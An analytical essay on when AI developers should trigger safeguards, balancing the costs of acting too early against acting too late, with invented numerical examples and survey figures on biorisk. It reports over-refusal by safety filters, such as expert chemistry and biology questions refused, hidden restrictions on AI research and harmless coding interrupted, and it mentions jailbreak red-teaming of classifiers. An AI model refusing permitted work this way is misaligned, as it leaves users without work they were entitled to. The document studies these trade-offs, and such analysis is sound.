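| 46 specialists | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
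| 77 forecasters | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The middle estimates of the added risk are close for a subject with so little data, between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, but they were not made independently. Righetti's reviewers had read his reasoning before they answered, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. His superforecasters had also taken part in the survey of 46 specialists, which he helped to write. Individual estimates vary far more. Among the 77 forecasters in the later Forecasting Research Institute survey, a quarter put the yearly risk without further advances at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

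There is also some evidence that people overstate how much they will change their minds. The 46 specialists gave their figure of 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test. Most did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. When the institute surveyed the 77 forecasters some months later, their median was still 0.3 per cent. The groups and questions differed, but the later group evidently did not think that passing the test had made an epidemic five times as likely. The forecasters lowered their median to 0.2 per cent after learning that AI had given novices no measurable help in the laboratory trial.

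Righetti's central estimates imply 12,000 more deaths a year. Valued at $8.75 million each, those deaths would cost about $100 billion a year, or nearly $9 billion a month. At $1.3 million each, they would cost $1.3 billion a month. Both figures are for a world without further precautions, so a developer would still have to multiply them by the share of deaths that its own safeguards would prevent.

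The 12,000 is a difference between medians, but the quantile rule uses average losses. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with that interval has an average of about 79,000, compared with his median of 14,000. The same calculation for today's risk gives about 9,000, so the average increase would be around 70,000 deaths a year, almost six times the difference between the medians. The multiple depends on the shape of the upper tail, which nobody knows well, but a developer who uses the median of such a skewed forecast will underestimate the cost of acting too late.

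### The invented example

Suppose that the developer in the invented cyber example is worried about one kind of disaster. It estimates that a model past the danger level adds 1 per cent a year to the probability of an attack costing $1 trillion, and that its safeguards would prevent half of that risk. The avoidable probability is 0.5 per cent a year, so the late cost is

0.005 × $1 trillion / 12 ≈ $417 million a month.

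This happens to equal the monthly cost of a 1 per cent rise in cybercrime. If the safeguards would also have prevented such a rise, the cost of acting too late would double. A developer that considers only spectacular attacks may therefore miss half the harm.

The developer is unsure about all three inputs. The last column of the table shows what happens when one input changes and the other two stay at their central values.

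| Invented input | Low | Central | High | Late cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability per year | 0.2% | 1% | 2.5% | $83 million to $1.0 billion |
| Share prevented | 25% | 50% | 80% | $208 million to $667 million |
| Cost of the disaster | $200 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $83 million to $4.2 billion |

With all three inputs low, the avoidable probability is 0.05 per cent a year and the late cost is $8 million a month. With all three high, the avoidable probability is 2 per cent a year and the late cost is $17 billion a month, about 2,000 times as much. The cost of the disaster accounts for about half of this spread on a logarithmic scale, which suits numbers that multiply. It varies by a factor of 50, while the added probability varies by a factor of 12.5 and the share prevented by a factor of 3.2.

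The two extremes are less likely than they may appear. If the three inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, and each has a 90 per cent chance of lying within its range, the 90 per cent interval for the late cost is about $34 million to $4.1 billion a month. The average is about $1.1 billion, more than twice the central case, because, as in Righetti's model, errors on the high side are much larger in dollars than errors on the low side.

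The share prevented contributes least to the spread, but it deserves attention because it is the part of the late cost that the developer can most easily measure and control. The developer can test its own safeguards, for instance by paying people to break them, but it can't run an experiment on the cost of a trillion-dollar attack. It can also raise the share prevented with better engineering.

### Losses with no obvious upper limit

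The high case stops at $10 trillion, but the formula sets no upper limit. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this is a fundamental problem for some catastrophes. A limited record of past events cannot establish the scale of the possible damage, because the worst outcomes hardly appear in it. Forecasters who account for this uncertainty get a fat-tailed distribution, even after learning all they can from the data. The expected loss can then be infinite, a result that became known as the dismal theorem.

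Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an avoidable loss of at least $100 billion, and that losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Raising the largest possible loss from $1 trillion to $10 trillion adds $1.15 billion to the expected yearly loss. Each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, so the expected loss grows without limit as the largest possible loss rises. If losses ten times as large were only about three times as rare, each tenfold increase would add about three times as much as the one before.

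If the late cost were infinite, the quantile rule would require a developer to apply the stronger safeguards to every model, however weak. The same reasoning would apply to every other danger with a fat tail, so the rule would not help the developer decide which danger to tackle first.

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people would pay without limit to avoid even a tiny chance of the worst outcomes. But societies accept small risks of very bad outcomes in exchange for ordinary benefits. Nordhaus also considered how far people can learn about a danger in time to act on it, as Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* explains. If they can, an early mistake need not lead to the worst outcome.

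The reply makes the calculation usable again, provided that the developer chooses a largest loss to count. The effect of that choice depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. In the example where losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, raising the limit from $100 trillion to ten times that amount raises the expected loss from $4 billion to $5.1 billion a year. If they are only three times as rare, the same change raises it from $31 billion to almost $100 billion. A developer should therefore publish its limit and show the result with a limit ten times higher. For natural epidemics, Righetti cites evidence that the probability falls off faster above about a million deaths, which favours the first case. An engineered virus might not follow that pattern.

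### Whether human extinction can have a price

Multiplying the American value of a statistical life by eight billion people gives $70,000 trillion. At that value, an avoidable extinction risk of 1 in 14 million a year would cost as much as the entire central case of the invented example. No forecasting method can distinguish that risk from one a thousand times smaller. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median specialist in biological risk put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 per cent. If extinction is included, the estimated cost of acting too late therefore depends mainly on a guess about a tiny probability.

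The price itself is also doubtful. People reveal the value of a statistical life when they accept or refuse small risks in a world that will carry on without them. Those choices are weak evidence of the value of preventing the loss of everyone at once, along with all later generations. A developer that accepts any risk of extinction in return for some benefit could be said to imply a price, as Arrow and colleagues argued about shortages, but that price is informative only if the developer knows how large the risk is, and here it does not.

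It seems better to leave extinction out of the dollar figure and set a separate limit on its probability, with the reasons stated. The cost of acting too late then covers only disasters that humanity would survive, and the trigger has to account for that cost and keep the probability of extinction within the limit. That probability is still hard to estimate, but this approach keeps an unreliable guess out of a dollar figure that looks precise.

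### Harm that cannot be undone

A developer that starts its safeguards too early can switch them off later, but if it starts too late, some of the harm may be permanent. Deaths are the clearest example, and stolen model weights are another. Lost data and money are easier to replace. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected attacks by AI agents to be large but thought society could probably recover if it prepared.

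The formula can include irreversible harm if the developer counts later consequences in the month that causes them. In a hypothetical case, each late month brings a 2 per cent chance that the model is stolen, and a stolen copy adds $100 million of harm a month. If the copy stays useful to criminals for five years, the theft risk adds $120 million to the cost of each late month. If equally capable models become freely available after six months, the copy adds no further harm from then on, and the theft risk adds only $12 million.

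### When open-weight models are close behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Once they pass the danger level too, a company's safeguards on its own model prevent much less harm, because attackers can use an open-weight model instead. Acting too late may therefore do a lot of harm in the months before open-weight models reach that level, and little afterwards.

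The effect on the trigger depends on the lag before open-weight models catch up. Suppose that, in the invented example, the safeguards prevent harm worth nine times the early cost in each month of the lag, and none afterwards. The safeguards are then worth having at a given level only if the probability that danger began within the lag is at least 10 per cent.

| Lag of open-weight models | Trigger at a cost ratio of 9 |
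|---|---|
| No open-weight models | 57.2 |
| 12 months | 57.6 |
| 6 months | 59.7 |
| 3 months | 65.5 |
| Less than about 2.5 months | Safeguards never worthwhile |

A six-month lag greatly reduces how much harm the company can prevent, but it delays the trigger by only two and a half points. This is because each month of protection still matters while the lag lasts, and the company does not know when that period will begin. If the lag is very short, safeguards help for only a few weeks, and the company is unlikely to have them running during those weeks, so there is little reason to use them.

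The calculation probably understates what a delay can achieve. If software makers use the six months to find and fix the flaws that a new model would expose, attacks using those flaws will not happen later either. Attackers may also lack the computers or the skill to run a large open-weight model well, so it does not fully replace a closed one. The cost of acting too late should include the loss of these benefits, which could justify safeguards even when the lag is short.

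A company that publishes its own weights, by contrast, cannot treat future open-weight models as outside its control, because its own release may be the one that lets attackers catch up. Anterola and colleagues point out that open weights can create more exposure than public access to a closed model, because users can copy and retrain them, remove their protections and build them into automated tools.

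The same is partly true of closed developers. Each can correctly observe that its own caution would prevent less harm because of its rivals' models. If they all lower their estimates of the cost of acting too late for that reason, they will all act later. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem". One company's cost of acting too late is therefore a poor guide to the harm that the companies could prevent together.

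## Estimating the cost of acting too early

The early cost is the loss that a month of needless safeguards causes for a developer, its users and the people who would have benefited from their work. Some parts, such as the computing power that filters use and the harmless requests they refuse, are easier to measure than the late cost because they occur every day. Other parts depend on how customers, scientists and rivals would have behaved without the safeguards, which nobody can observe.

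| Component | How a developer could measure it |
|---|---|
| Running the safeguards | Extra computing per request, plus the pay of staff who review alerts and vet users |
| Legitimate requests refused | Share of harmless requests blocked, times the value of each to the user |
| Lost revenue | Sales to customers who leave or buy less, minus the computing they would have used |
| Delayed release | Months of delay, times what the new model adds to profits and to users' benefits |
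| Benefits lost to users | The smallest payment users would accept to go without the model |
| Research slowed | Progress of similar projects with and without access |

The rows overlap, so a developer has to take care not to count the same loss twice. For example, a late release lowers sales and leaves users without the model.

The estimate should include only costs that depend on the starting date. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If a company will need such work within a year anyway, it loses at most a year's return on the money by starting now. At an annual return of 10 per cent, bringing a $60 million project forward by a year costs $6 million, or $500,000 a month.

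### Each response has its own early cost

A developer that reaches a threshold can choose among responses with very different costs. It can add filters and logs while still selling the product. Offering a model only to vetted customers gives up most of its market, and a training pause, like OpenAI's two-week one in 2026, may also delay later models. The cost of acting too early therefore depends on the response, and one threshold may need separate triggers for different responses.

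The late cost in the invented example was $417 million a month. If filters could prevent that harm for $4 million a month, the cost ratio would be 104 and the trigger about 47. If only a restricted release could prevent it, at $100 million a month, the ratio would be 4.2 and the trigger about 61, which would be reached more than a year later. A developer that already runs filters should count only the harm they would miss when calculating the ratio for a restricted release, which would raise that release's trigger further.

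### Filters and logs

The best-measured safeguards are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, smaller AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. They learn from examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first version, published in early 2025, raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these increases had limited its practical use.

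Their replacement adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. Most of the saving comes from running a stronger, more expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges. A probe finds these by screening all traffic. It reads the main model's own internal computations, which takes almost no extra computing. The researchers ran the system in the background for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. It was also harder to defeat than the first version. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single technique that got detailed answers to all the test questions about weapons.

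Suppose a developer handles 10 billion requests a month and each false refusal costs a user 50 cents' worth of time. False refusals would cost users $19 million a month at the first version's rate and $2.5 million at the newer rate. A developer that relied on the 2025 figures would overestimate severalfold the cost of deploying this kind of filter early, and would set the trigger for deploying it too high.

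Logging needs little computing but can still drive customers away. For Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to detect misuse. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this requirement among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. By September, Anthropic was again letting eligible customers use its best public model without data retention, while it prepared a system that keeps the records in customers' own cloud storage.

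Anthropic's broadest statement about cost concerns ASL-3, the safeguards it has applied since May 2025 to models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. They include filters and protection against theft of the model weights. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gave no figure and warned that the same might not be true of higher levels. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The cost of ASL-3 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the next level.

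### Who loses when filters refuse

An average refusal rate can be low because most people never ask about the blocked subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reported that the filters wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from a general exam but 26 per cent of those from an expert-level exam. A chemist would have been refused far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors.

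The pattern was more extreme with Fable 5. Anthropic released the same model under two names, Fable 5 with strict filters for the public and Mythos 5 with some filters lifted for vetted organisations. Fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions set off a filter, but at first the filters caught almost every question about biology. When a filter fires, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user loses only the difference between the two models. Even so, users reported harmless sessions stopping mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

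Two months after the launch, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and cut these interventions by about 85 per cent. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had knowingly started with a crude filter because waiting for a better one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Professional biologists gained little from the change, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model. The cost of acting too early can be much higher in a new filter's first months than later, so the quantile rule needs an average over the whole period in which the safeguards might run needlessly.

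Biologists could lose a lot if a developer restricts access to a model too early. Anthropic's protein designers worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5. The next version, Mythos 5.1, designed proteins for 12 targets, and nearly half of the proteins attached to their target as intended, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. A researcher without access can still use older models and other companies' products, so the loss is smaller than the gap between those success rates.

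A coding test can measure how much programmers lose to stricter filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, scored 55.8 per cent. Some of the gap may be due to chance. Fable 5.1's new security filters interrupted coding sessions about 60 per cent less often than before.

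Filters can slow AI research too. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on some work on developing frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic made the restrictions visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden restrictions hinder researchers more than visible ones, because people who don't know that a model is restricted won't know to switch to another.

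Developers cannot always tell a false refusal from a correct one, even afterwards. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted work by several scientists that might have aided biological weapons, but that it could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). A measured false-refusal rate therefore depends partly on how labellers judge such cases.

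### What a later release costs

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Delaying one model by a month costs far less than that, because customers keep paying for the older ones. Mowshowitz puts the company's growth at 45 per cent over three months, or about 13 per cent a month. If a delay set the whole business back by a month, revenue would be about $660 million a month lower until the company caught up. That is close to an upper limit, since growth does not depend on one release and lower sales would also reduce the company's computing costs.

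On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which provided an unplanned, rough test of this cost. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts made before and after the order. Its central forecast of annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the chance that Anthropic would go public by then fell from 88 to 78 per cent, and the low end of the company's forecast value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The forecasts recovered half to three quarters of these losses once the government lifted the order,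 and Anthropic went public in November, earlier than the central forecast.

This suggests that a company can survive a delay of about three weeks, but it cannot show that such a delay is cheap. The revenue forecast ranged from $58 billion to $145 billion, which is too wide to detect even a loss of several hundred million dollars. The forecast also came from only one forecaster, and the company's other models stayed on sale during the suspension.

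Users lose more from a delay than the company does if the model is worth more to them than its price. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Users' average answer was $98, or about $8 billion a month for 82 million users. The answers date from the early years of the technology, and they value all generative AI together, whereas a delay removes only one model's improvement over the alternatives. If a new model made AI 5 per cent more valuable to a fifth of those users, a month's delay would cost them about $80 million.

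Whether these benefits are lost or only deferred depends on the response. If a company releases one model a month late and the next on schedule, users lose one month of the first model's advantage. If it pauses training and every later model also arrives a month late, users stay a month behind until the company catches up. The total loss can then be many times larger, although rivals' models will make up for part of it.

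### The argument from lives

About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that medicine may one day cure. If AI will speed up those cures, delaying it could lead to more deaths. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, gives the benefits of AI as one reason against stopping its development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for slowing down enough to manage the risks.

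The number of lives lost to a delay is the number of deaths that the eventual advances would prevent each year, multiplied by how many years the delay postpones those advances. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent 1 per cent of all deaths, or 600,000 a year. If a month's delay at one company postponed the advances by a full month, 50,000 people would die who might have lived. If it postponed them by an hour, the number would be about 68. At the lowest value per death that Righetti considered, $1.3 million, these losses would cost $65 billion and $89 million.

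The estimated delay to new treatments is the weakest part of the calculation. New medicines need laboratory work and years of clinical trials, so designing a molecule a month sooner may not make the treatment available a month sooner. Scientists can also use other companies' models in the meantime. A developer can often avoid delaying medicine while still protecting the public by giving vetted biologists access, as Anthropic began to do in 2026. Filters on hacking requests hardly affect medical research.

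Unlike a delayed convenience, though, a delayed cure cannot help patients who have already died. This argument deserves weight when the response is a long, industry-wide pause, which could delay medical progress by nearly as long as the pause lasts. But for one company's filters, a dollar figure for lives would depend almost entirely on a guess about how many hours or days the filters delay a cure. The last section left extinction out of the cost of acting too late for a similar reason. A developer will set its trigger too high if it includes speculative cures in the cost of acting too early but leaves speculative disasters out of the cost of acting too late.

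### What defenders lose

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often make the same requests of a model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". It planned to combine filters and monitoring with greater access for vetted defenders.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives some idea of what defenders can gain. From April 2026, the company offered Mythos Preview to selected security teams and makers of critical software instead of the public. By early June, those partners had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Mozilla alone reported 271 in Firefox, as Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* notes.

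These numbers measure what defenders with access to the model gained, and they allow only a guess at what defenders without access lost. Everyone who updates Firefox benefits when Mozilla repairs a flaw, including organisations without access, so the loss falls mainly on those whose own software no partner examined. A developer could estimate this loss by giving a random half of applicants access for a few months and comparing how many serious flaws each half found and fixed.

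Access widened over the year but remained uneven. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. From September, ordinary users could use Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities, but not to write attacks that exploit them. Its filters still redirected penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. At first, only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so defenders elsewhere waited longer.

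A restriction keeps defenders from using the model both before and after danger begins, so their loss affects both the cost of acting too early and the cost of acting too late. Before danger begins, the loss is part of the cost of acting too early, because attackers could not have done serious harm with the model. After danger begins, the developer should subtract the loss from the harm that the restriction prevents.

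The end of the June suspension shows how a safeguard can disrupt users' work with almost no benefit. The suspension order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and acknowledged that the filter would interrupt harmless coding more often. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed, so the filter disrupted programmers' work with little or no gain in safety.

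### False alarms

Safeguards that turn out to be needless may also make people less likely to heed the next warning. Most American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

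*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), by contrast, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the local share of false alarms did not predict whether they took protective action. People had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. The casualty study measures a more important outcome, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that its statistics did not capture.

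It is hard to say how far either result applies to AI, because people know within an hour or so whether a tornado came but may never learn whether a model would have been dangerous without its safeguards. The more realistic worry is that ambiguous warnings persuade nobody. Anthropic applied safeguards to models without knowing whether they had crossed its biological threshold, and later concluded that its uncertainty had left it with a weak case for action by governments and other companies.

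The cost of a false alarm comes once, however many months too early the alarm is. If K is that cost, raising the trigger by one point saves K with probability f(T), the chance that danger begins within that point and the alarm is therefore no longer false. The condition for the best trigger becomes

a × (1 − F(T)) + K × f(T) = b × F(T)

In the invented example, with a cost ratio of 9, the trigger rises from 57.2 to 57.7 if a false alarm costs as much as five months of needless safeguards, and to 59.5 if it costs as much as twenty months. Even a substantial false-alarm cost therefore justifies only a modest delay.

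### Ground lost to less careful rivals

Caution can send customers to a competitor. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its filters. Enforcing usage rules can also cost sales. Customers Anthropic had flagged for breaking its policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). At the third quarter's level of sales, that would be roughly $280 million to $400 million a month, though many of those breaches may have been unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

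A company loses revenue with each customer who leaves, but society loses much less if the customer finds an equally good product elsewhere. This difference matters for regulators. The public is worse off if the rival is less careful, because the same users then have weaker safeguards and the cautious company has less influence on the industry. Amodei argues that a company can do more to move others towards safer practices when it leads, and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. However, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development by itself.

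A developer can estimate this cost by multiplying the share of customers who leave by the extra harm each would cause or suffer using the rival's product. Nobody has published such an estimate. The argument is also convenient for any company that would rather not wait, so a developer that uses it should name the rival, say how much weaker the rival's safeguards are, and count the customers who left.

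Early caution also has some commercial advantages. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called this an unusual position that could pay off in the long run. Rivals sometimes follow a cautious company. After Anthropic introduced filters for biological weapons, some other developers adopted similar ones, which reduces the disadvantage of having them. Running filters early also helps engineers make them cheaper.

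### The invented example

Suppose the developer in the invented example puts filters on all hacking-related requests and gives the unfiltered model only to vetted security teams. It spends $300 million a month running its models, so filters that add 1 per cent to that bill cost $3 million a month. The other figures are its staff's estimates.

| Invented input, in millions of dollars a month | Low | Central | High |
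|---|---|---|---|
| Running filters and logs | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Reviewing alerts and vetting users | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Profit lost on refused requests and departing customers | 1 | 6 | 35 |
| Benefits lost to users, including defenders | 1 | 8 | 45 |
| **Early cost** | **4** | **20** | **100** |

The estimated cost of acting too early is therefore $20 million a month, with a range of $4 million to $100 million. For a company of Anthropic's size, $20 million would be about a third of 1 per cent of monthly revenue, so the figures suit a smaller developer. They exclude lives lost to slower medical progress, because filters on hacking requests would barely slow it, and harm done by less careful rivals, because the developer has no evidence of it. They apply only if the model stays on sale. A delayed release or a training pause would need a separate and probably much larger estimate.

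The four components are likely to rise and fall together, because a broader filter refuses more requests, loses more customers and keeps the model from more defenders. It is therefore reasonable to add up the low and high columns to get a range for the total. If the cost of acting too early is roughly lognormal and has a 90 per cent chance of lying within that range, its average is about $32 million a month.

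## Choosing a trigger when the cost ratio is known only within a wide range

In the invented example, acting too late costs $417 million a month and acting too early costs $20 million, so the central cost ratio is about 21. The developer's forecast of the test score at which it should act has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 11.6. The quantile rule gives a trigger score of 40.5.

Both costs are very uncertain. Dividing the lowest late cost ($8 million) by the highest early cost ($100 million) gives a ratio of 0.08 and a trigger of 76.5. Dividing the highest late cost ($17 billion) by the lowest early cost ($4 million) gives a ratio of about 4,200 and a trigger of 19.6. The triggers are 57 points apart, or nearly five years of progress. Most of that range comes from combining the estimates badly, so it doesn't make the calculation useless.

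### Combining the ranges

The cost ratio depends on four uncertain inputs: the added probability of a disaster, its cost, the share of the harm that safeguards would prevent, and the early cost. Each input has about a 5 per cent chance of being above its range and the same chance of being below it. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four lie beyond the ends that make the ratio highest is 1 in 160,000. The ratio could also get that high with one very extreme input and three moderately extreme ones. Including such combinations, the chance of a ratio above 4,200 is still only about 1 in 1,000 if the inputs are roughly lognormal, and the chance of one below 0.08 is the same.

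Multiplying extreme inputs repeats the mistake of subtracting a separate worst case for every test error. Bogen (1994) pointed out in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* that the extra caution depends on the number of inputs and how uncertain each one is. Two analysts with the same attitude to risk can therefore reach very different answers.

A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one used to forecast the danger level, avoids this. The middle 90 per cent of its results is a 90 per cent range for the ratio.

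For roughly lognormal inputs, a pocket calculator is enough. The highest added probability is 12.5 times the lowest, and the corresponding factors for the share prevented, the cost of the disaster and the early cost are 3.2, 50 and 25. Their base-10 logarithms are 1.10, 0.51, 1.70 and 1.40. Adding these gives 4.70, which is the factor of 50,000 between the two extreme ratios. But independent errors partly cancel, so the developer should combine the logarithms in the same way as the standard deviations of the test errors:

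√(1.10² + 0.51² + 1.70² + 1.40²) ≈ 2.51

The 90 per cent range for the cost ratio runs from about 1 to 335, a factor of about 320, so the trigger lies between about 60 and 28. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range is about 19, slightly below the central ratio of 21, because the central estimates are not exactly halfway along their own ranges.

The inputs may be correlated. If experts who expect more attacks also expect costlier ones, with a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to between 0.7 and 500. A correlation can also narrow the range, as when broader filters prevent more harm but also cost more, so the two effects partly cancel in the ratio. A simulation can account for both correlations if the developer samples the correlated inputs jointly.

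### The cost of using the wrong ratio

The table shows the developer's expected loss from using the wrong cost ratio, as a multiple of the lowest expected loss, which the true ratio would give. The figures hold for any normal forecast, whatever its mean and standard deviation.

| True ratio | Developer uses 1 (no margin) | Uses 9 | Uses 19 | Uses 99 | Uses 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 2.11 | 2.92 | 3.87 |
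| 9 | 2.27 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.34 | 1.76 |
| 19 | 3.87 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
| 99 | 15.0 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 999 | 118 | 14.4 | 6.69 | 1.70 | 1.00 |

A rough estimate of the ratio is far better than none. A developer that assumes a ratio of 19 when the true ratio is 99 raises its expected loss by 40 per cent, and the reverse error raises it by only 16 per cent. A developer that ignores the ratio and sets the trigger at its best estimate, with no margin, multiplies its expected loss by 15 if the true ratio is 99.

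At an early cost of $20 million a month, the 40 per cent comes to about $250 million and the 16 per cent to about $77 million. Khanra and Soman (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*, proved the general result behind this difference. If running out costs more than overstocking, and demand follows a symmetrical curve with a single peak, ordering too little costs more than ordering too much by the same amount. They also said the most elusive cost in the model is the customer goodwill lost when a shop runs out. The late cost is just as elusive for an AI developer, so one torn between two ratios above 1 has some reason to prefer the higher one.

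Small errors in the cost ratio hardly matter. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) slightly varied the assumed cost of running out of stock in tests on sales data, and found no material difference in the cost of the resulting decisions. This is reassuring about errors of a few per cent, but developers could easily misjudge the ratio by a factor of five.

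If both costs are lognormal with the ranges given earlier, the developer's expected loss with the best single trigger is about $850 million. Learning both costs before choosing the trigger would reduce that loss to about $610 million, so knowing the ratio exactly would be worth about $240 million. Halving the standard deviation of the danger-level forecast, from 10 points to 5, would be worth about $290 million, even if the costs stayed as uncertain as they are now.

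### When a rough ratio is not enough

Khanra and Soman warn that the newsvendor model is much more sensitive to a wrong decision than the best-known inventory formula, which tells a shop how much to put in each order when demand is steady and known. Under that formula, a shop that orders twice the ideal quantity raises its costs by only 25 per cent. The penalties in the table are much larger. Using a ratio of 19 when the true ratio is 999 multiplies the expected loss by nearly seven, and using 99 when the true ratio is 1 nearly triples the loss. The second mistake is a real danger for expensive responses such as a long training pause, whose ratio may be close to 1 even if the ratio for filters is 100.

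The table also assumes that the normal forecast is right, and a precise ratio is of little use when the tail of the forecast is badly wrong. If the developer knows the ratio is exactly 99, but the true distribution is a Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, its expected loss is 44 per cent higher than it needed to be. That is about as bad as using a ratio of 19 by mistake. At a ratio of 999, the expected loss is 3.4 times what it needed to be.

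### Averaging over the possible ratios

If the developer can put probabilities on the two costs, and the costs are independent of where danger begins, it can minimise its average loss by using the average of each cost in the quantile rule. The average late cost is about $1.08 billion a month and the average early cost about $32 million, so the ratio is about 33 and the trigger is 38.1.

Averaging the ratio itself gives about 87, which would set the trigger at 33.6, more than four months too early. The average is this high because the ratio becomes very large whenever the early cost is very low, but a low early cost does not make acting late any more expensive in dollars.

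Losses with no obvious upper limit are a problem for this method too. If the developer raised the top of its range for the cost of the disaster from $10 trillion to $100 trillion, the ratio of the averages would rise from 33 to about 310 and the trigger would fall to 28.4.

Someone who has no idea which ratios are more likely might give them all equal weight. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this procedure essentially arbitrary. The invented example supports this, because two ways of assigning equal weight give different triggers and neither is obviously neutral. With a fixed early cost, treating every ratio from 1 to 335 as equally likely gives an average of 168 and a trigger of 30.9. Treating every doubling of the ratio as equally likely gives an average of about 57 and a trigger of 35.5.

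### Limiting regret

A developer that doesn't trust its probabilities can choose the trigger whose largest regret across the range is smallest. A trigger's regret at a given cost ratio is how much more the developer would lose with that trigger than with the best trigger for that ratio. If the early cost is fixed, the largest regret is always at one end of the range, so the developer needs only two calculations for each trigger.

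If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 335 and acting early costs $20 million a month, a trigger of about 36 minimizes the developer's largest possible regret, the amount it loses beyond what it had to. This is the same trigger as for a known ratio of 53. The regret is about $300 million if the true ratio is either 1 or 335. With the trigger of 40.5 from the central estimates, the largest regret would be about $1.15 billion.

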